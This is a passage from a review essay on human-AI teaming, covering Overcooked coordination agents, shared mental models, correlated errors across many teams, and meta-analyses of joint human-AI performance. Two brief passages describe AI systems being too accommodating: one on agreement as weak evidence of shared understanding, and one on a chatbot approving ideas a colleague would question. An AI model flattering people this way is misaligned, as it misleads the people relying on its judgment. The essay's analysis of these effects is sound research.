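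The combined method's advantage may come only partly from combining the two kinds of variety. The method also involved more training than CEC, since the partners and the new agent each trained for 3 billion steps, and it included a prediction task that CEC lacked. Removing that task clearly lowered the combined agent's scores with simulated partners, but the researchers didn't test this version with people. Greater variety among the partners seems an unlikely explanation, because by Zhang and colleagues' measure they differed from each other about as much as FCP's partners did and less than those of two other methods.

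### How new were the new kitchens?

The "unseen" kitchens in the CEC experiments were fairly familiar to the agents. The generator starts from the walls of the five standard kitchens, and its final check covers only the positions of the equipment. So a CEC agent tested in Coordination Ring had probably trained between the same walls many times, with the pots and onions in different places. Zhang et al. used the same method of generating kitchens. You et al. generated their kitchens from scratch, so their study is a somewhat stronger test of environment shift, though it had only 20 participants.

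The recipe, the controls and the scoring never changed either. In a more demanding test, a pot would break halfway through, a recipe would be added, or part of the kitchen would be hidden from one chef. Designers could add any of these changes to the generator, but then the agent would have practised them. The drone crews' trainers faced the same difficulty, because practising the disruptions they anticipated may not prepare a team for others.

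The evidence also comes mostly from one game. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. The exceptions here are small grid games, including one in which four agents must spread out to four goals. In that game, state blocking averaged 957 out of 1,000 with partners from other runs, while FCP averaged 236. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) extends Overcooked to teams of three. Partners can't talk in any of these games, whereas a person and a language model would normally settle on a convention by talking.

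The sessions were short too. Kang and colleagues' participants played for a minute at a time, and Zhang and colleagues' played one game of 200 steps with each agent. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people learn to work around an agent's habits during a game, which mostly helps the rigid self-play agents. Over weeks with a rigid agent, a person could learn that it always goes clockwise, and much of the advantage of an adaptable agent might disappear. Short tests are a better guide to first meetings, or to the day after an agent is updated, than to long partnerships.

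Only the agents had varied training. The people got a tutorial at most, so these experiments can't show whether varied practice would help the human teammates, as it may have helped the drone crews.

### What the human partners understood

None of the four papers from 2025 and 2026 measured what people understood about their AI partners. Participants rated how consistent, adaptable or frustrating an agent was, but nobody asked them to predict what it would do next. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had seen signs of such understanding in Cramped Room, where some people worked out which route the agent stuck to when carrying soup and kept it clear.

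Zhang and colleagues did measure the reverse, how well their agent predicted people's movements. It did better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games where the pair scored higher. Its internal state also contained a rough estimate of its partner's skill, and the people it classed as most skilled reported the most experience with the game on average. The agent adjusted its play to its partner's skill. In one situation with a well-trained artificial partner, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot and leave the rest to its partner. With a beginner, it preferred to finish filling the fuller pot itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

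*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) addresses the person's understanding of the agent by drawing arrows on the screen to show where the AI chef will probably go. The arrows give people a prediction but don't show whether they could make one themselves. To test that, an experimenter could pause the game, ask the player which pot the agent will use next, and compare the answer with what the agent does.

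The result might not favour the adaptable agents. A self-play agent that always uses the top pot is easy to predict after a few minutes, while an agent that changes pots to suit its partner may not be. People in Jha and colleagues' study rated CEC agents the most consistent, but they may have meant consistently helpful, which a person can judge without being able to predict where the agent will go next.

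## What carries over from human teams to human-AI teams

Much of the advice about human-AI teams comes from research on people. Tong, for example, notes that decades of studies link better shared mental models to better performance in human teams, and concludes that a human-AI team must develop shared models too. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. In human teams, shared mental models cause better performance.
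2. They do so by letting members predict each other.
3. An AI system can predict people, and people can predict it, in the ways that coordination requires.
4. Measures designed for people also work for AI systems, so researchers can check whether a mixed team shares anything.
5. Training that improves human teams by this route will therefore improve mixed teams.

The last step, the conclusion, could be true even if the argument for it fails, because training can help a team in other ways.

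### Teammates, tools or something new

People treat computers as teammates under some conditions. In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other, and those participants formed a team relationship with it. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers can extrapolate from human teams because human-AI teams also share goals, divide work and learn from repeated feedback.

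Others think the comparison misleads designers. By 2007, critics in robotics were arguing that people would reject robots as teammates because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self and may be untrustworthy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from one of his books, he argues that computers are never liable or accountable, and he prefers the term "tele-bots" for devices that people control. In his lecture slides, he adds that computers have abilities of their own, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors. A designer who tries to copy a human colleague might neglect these abilities.

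The disagreement matters because an AI needs a picture of its user if it is a teammate, but not if it is a tool. The user needs an accurate picture of the AI in either case. In the experiment with an AI that advised people on placing relief supplies, the person's picture of the AI clearly affected the score, but the AI's picture of the person did not. That result fits the tool view better, but this AI only gave advice. An artificial drone pilot also has to anticipate when its navigator needs information. Research on human teams therefore seems more useful the more the person's and the AI's actions depend on each other.

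A third group keeps the human theory as a starting point but doubts that all of it still applies. The four researchers who made the case for extrapolation qualified it a year later in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They point out that human teammates usually stay aligned by comparing what they expected with what happened and correcting the difference. They argue that this may fail with an AI agent whose plans and objectives keep changing, and that repeated updating could increase the divergence. Their paper is a commentary, and they do not test the claim.

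Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, propose that how a user responds to a disagreement with an AI depends largely on whether they see it as a tool or a teammate. A user who sees a tool will treat the disagreement as a technical matter and look at the evidence, while one who sees a teammate may feel unsupported and may need to talk it through with the AI. Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary because there have been few humanlike conflicts between people and AI systems to study.

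In their 2024 review, Schmutz and colleagues warn that researchers may miss new dynamics if they rely too heavily on human team theory, and may overlook well-established concepts if they ignore it. They also consider many of the "AI teammates" in experiments to be tools. If so, a disappointing result with one of them is weak evidence about whether human team theory would apply to an AI that worked as a teammate.

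### Sharing, predicting and directing

Shared mental models probably have a modest causal effect on performance in human teams, based on reasonable but mostly indirect evidence. Cross-training increased both model sharing and coordination, and tank platoons' mental models predicted performance more strongly in a new environment than in a familiar one. However, drone crews given perturbation training outperformed cross-trained crews in two of three tests, even though they shared less teamwork knowledge.

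There is less evidence that shared mental models help teams by letting members predict each other's actions. Shared models seemed to help pairs in the flight simulator by improving their coordination, but the researchers did not ask the pairs to predict each other's actions. The weak results for action teams also count against the prediction explanation, since those teams should need prediction most.

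Team members can also coordinate without predicting each other well. Lindley and colleagues cite 2004 work on joint human-agent activity that lists "directability" alongside mutual predictability. A partner is directable if others can change what it does. A navigator who can't predict where the pilot will fly next may manage well enough if the pilot reliably turns in response to one short message. Lindley and colleagues also cite research on "boundary objects", such as a map that two groups interpret differently but can both use in their joint work.

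Designers may find it easier to make an AI directable than predictable. They can give people a way to stop it, limit its permissions or make it wait for approval, even if they can't explain why it does what it does. These controls would help only if people noticed a problem in time.

### Predicting an AI, and being predicted by one

In small, stable tasks, people and machines can learn to predict each other. Players learned which objects the AI adviser Marvin got wrong, and robots that swapped roles with a person became better at predicting where that person would place the next screw. But players struggled when Marvin's errors were less regular, and language models were often wrong about what guides in the Map Task thought their partners understood.

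Lou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about AI agents. In the shop example, the manager may not know which steps the agent will take to clean the customer list, whether its report of 212 duplicates is correct, or whether it is still effectively the same agent, because a developer can change its model, instructions, tools or memory between sessions. The manager can watch the steps and check the report, but may not know to look for an update.

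Unequal ability makes prediction harder still. Someone who could predict every move of a much stronger chess program could play as well as it does. Likewise, a person can't expect to predict every decision of an AI that is better at the job. But coordination usually requires less, as with the nurse and the surgeon. The person needs to know which part of the job the AI will do, when it will report back, what it will leave alone and where it tends to fail. Tests of shared understanding should focus on these points.

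A stronger partner can also lead people to try less hard. In their review, Schmutz and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent replaced one member of a team playing a video game. The teams had more coordination failures and performed worse, which Schmutz and colleagues attribute to the remaining people putting in less effort. The problem was greatest in teams of low and medium skill. Predicting the AI better might not help, because a person who correctly expects it to do most of the work has a reason to do less.

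People and AI systems also lack the shared experience that helps human teammates understand each other. A pilot can guess what a navigator means by imagining being in the navigator's position, because both have been tired, rushed and misunderstood. Language models have learned many human conventions from text, but people can't safely assume that a model will respond to the same things as obvious or alarming.

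An AI also doesn't have the same stake in the result as a human teammate. Lou and colleagues argue that shared norms and accountability constrain what human teammates do. A new employee will probably ask before deleting customer records, partly for fear of losing the job. The shop's agent has no job to lose, so the manager needs another reason to expect caution, such as past tests or a database that the agent can't edit. In their 2025 paper, Lou and colleagues add that an AI may be too accommodating and give people what they seem to want, in which case its agreement is weak evidence that it shares their understanding.

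### One model in many teams

A human pilot's bad habit affects one crew at a time, but a single AI model can work in thousands of teams and will repeat its errors wherever the same conditions recur. Suppose 1,000 teams face the same unusual case on the same day, and any partner has a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If the partners are 1,000 people whose errors are independent, about 20 teams will have a problem, and almost never more than 35. If the partner is one model that gives every team the same answer, there is a 98% chance that no team will have a problem and a 2% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of errors is 20 in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous errors may be much harder to correct.

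Relying on one model also gives up some of the benefit of combining different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI systems did better than either alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors that cancelled out.

One advantage of repeated errors is that people can pool what they learn about them. If one hospital discovers that a model misreads a certain kind of scan, it can warn every other hospital that uses the model, whereas knowing one radiologist's weak spots helps only that radiologist's colleagues. But the warning may go out of date with the next update, which can change the model for every team on the same day.

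Using one model in many teams also limits what an experiment can show. If 30 crews work with the same artificial pilot, the researchers have observed 30 groups of people but only one AI teammate. The results might be due to that particular pilot, and adding more crews wouldn't rule this out. A study of human crews would have the same weakness if one person flew with all 30. Researchers who want to generalise about AI teammates need to test several different ones.

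### Measures made for people

In the drilling and relief experiments, the AI was simple enough for researchers to read its model directly, which is much harder to do with a language model.

Questionnaires given to the human members pose a different problem because the answers can be ambiguous. In NeoCITIES, people in mixed teams rated their shared understanding much lower than people in all-human teams did. They may have understood the agents poorly, or they may have found it odd to say that software "understands" anything. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. Trust ratings are similarly ambiguous. Matthews and colleagues report that the scales used in robotics typically don't separate trust in a robot's competence from trust in its sincerity and ethics.

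People's behaviour can also depend on what they believe about a partner. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams outperformed teams with a supposed AI member that a human expert was secretly controlling, except on easy tasks, where there was no significant difference. In the drone simulator, by contrast, telling people that the pilot was synthetic made almost no difference to their mission scores. A difference between human and mixed teams may therefore come from the AI's behaviour, people's beliefs about it or both, and the balance seems to vary with the task.

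Measures based on actions avoid some of these difficulties because they apply to both people and machines. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Seo and colleagues used a program to infer from teammates' actions when their mental models had diverged in simulated healthcare scenarios. But the program required an explicit model of the task and of each teammate's behavior, which researchers rarely have for open-ended work.

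In June 2024, Schmutz and colleagues wrote that no study had quantitatively linked shared mental models to performance in mixed teams. The relief experiment had come close to doing so the year before by setting what each side knew and comparing scores. Their general conclusion that mixed teams usually underperform also calls for some caution, because they describe the mixed teams in NeoCITIES as the worst performers, while the original paper reports that the all-human teams scored lowest.

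### Whether training carries over

In one experiment, coordination training helped crews overcome more of a scripted pilot's failures. In another, people and robots worked together more smoothly after swapping roles. These results are encouraging, but neither shows that the training worked through shared models. The experiment with AdaPT, the fire-fighting robots' algorithm, did not isolate the effect of varied practice.

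A rough calculation suggests that shared mental models can't explain large gains from training. In human teams, the pooled correlation between sharing and performance was .33. Even if that correlation is entirely causal and carries over fully to mixed teams, training that raises sharing by half a standard deviation would raise performance by only about 0.17 standard deviations through sharing (0.5 × 0.33). An experiment would need nearly 600 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. The experiment with the scripted pilot had ten. If its benefits are real, either the training raised sharing by far more than half a standard deviation, or most of the benefit came from something else, such as the habit of sending information early.

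Human cross-training also has no exact equivalent when a teammate is a language model. A navigator can spend an hour in the pilot's seat, but people can't experience working as the model. They can only do its usual tasks, which teaches them about the work but not about the model's peculiar mistakes.

Developers can train a model once with many kinds of partner, and every team that uses it will benefit, whereas people may have to relearn the model's habits after an update. Knowing how to notice and test for a change would probably stay useful, which is a reason to vary the AI partner as well as the task when training people. The experiments with drone crews and AI advisers have not tested whether people trained this way cope better with a new AI partner.

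### How well people and AI perform together

Joint performance is easier to measure than shared understanding, and there is far more evidence on it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means the average person with AI outscores about 74% of people working alone.

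Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the numbers, and the review updates itself as new papers appear. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
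|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because whichever of the two scored higher may have done so partly by luck. In the 2026 analysis, that comparison also includes only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks the difference to −0.20.

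The averages don't show how much results differed between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). One of the studies shows this pattern in two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
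| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, the result supports the idea that people need to know where a partner fails. But people may also have shared more of the AI's mistakes on hotel reviews than on birds, and the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

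The results also depended on the type of task. Combinations did worse than the better member when people chose between fixed options (−0.27), but not when they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, not significantly different from zero). The result for creative tasks is somewhat encouraging for work with language models, but the later analysis of generative AI still found an average loss.

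*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when an AI is already better than a person at a decision, adding the person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The evidence for that exception was thin in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. By 2026 there was more evidence, and dividing the work was associated with better results against both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these experiments may have differed in other ways, and they didn't correct for the number of factors they examined. If the pattern holds, it would favour teaching people who does what over making team members' understanding of the task more alike.

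Neither analysis provides much evidence about the kind of teamwork that matters for a drone crew. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Both analyses included only experiments that also scored the person working alone, which rules out jobs that nobody can do alone. The 2026 analysis also excluded experiments in which a hidden person played the AI, and so left out much of the research on drone crews.

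*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that comes closer to ordinary teamwork because it included human pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one in commercial work. During a one-day online workshop in 2024, participants developed ideas for real products in their own part of the business. Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

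| Who worked on the proposal | Quality, in standard deviations above one person alone | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| A pair | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as a pair without it. Technical specialists working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial specialists commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. This is good evidence that AI can supply knowledge that a partner from another department would otherwise bring. It isn't evidence of coordination, because people can also get knowledge from a reference book without coordinating with it.

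Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from its standing in for a colleague. They base this on AI raising quality by 0.37 for individuals but only 0.15 for pairs, who already had a colleague. But the gain for pairs was not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with almost any share. The researchers partly acknowledge this by calling the estimate indicative.

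The high share of top proposals from pairs with AI is also uncertain. It was significantly higher than the share from individuals without AI, but not significantly higher than the share from pairs without AI (p = .19) or individuals with AI (p = .06).

Everyone started with five ideas and chose one to develop. Human pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time. The researchers suggest that a chatbot tends to approve of ideas that a colleague would question. The AI users still ended up with better proposals because their initial ideas were better.

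The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether people improved on what GPT-4 would have produced without them. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. The pairs were mostly strangers who worked together for a day, which is too short to develop the habits of an established team or to go through a change of AI model. The researchers also didn't measure what participants understood about the AI. They leave it to later work to find out how people form "theories of the AI mind" and whether those theories match the AI's uneven abilities.
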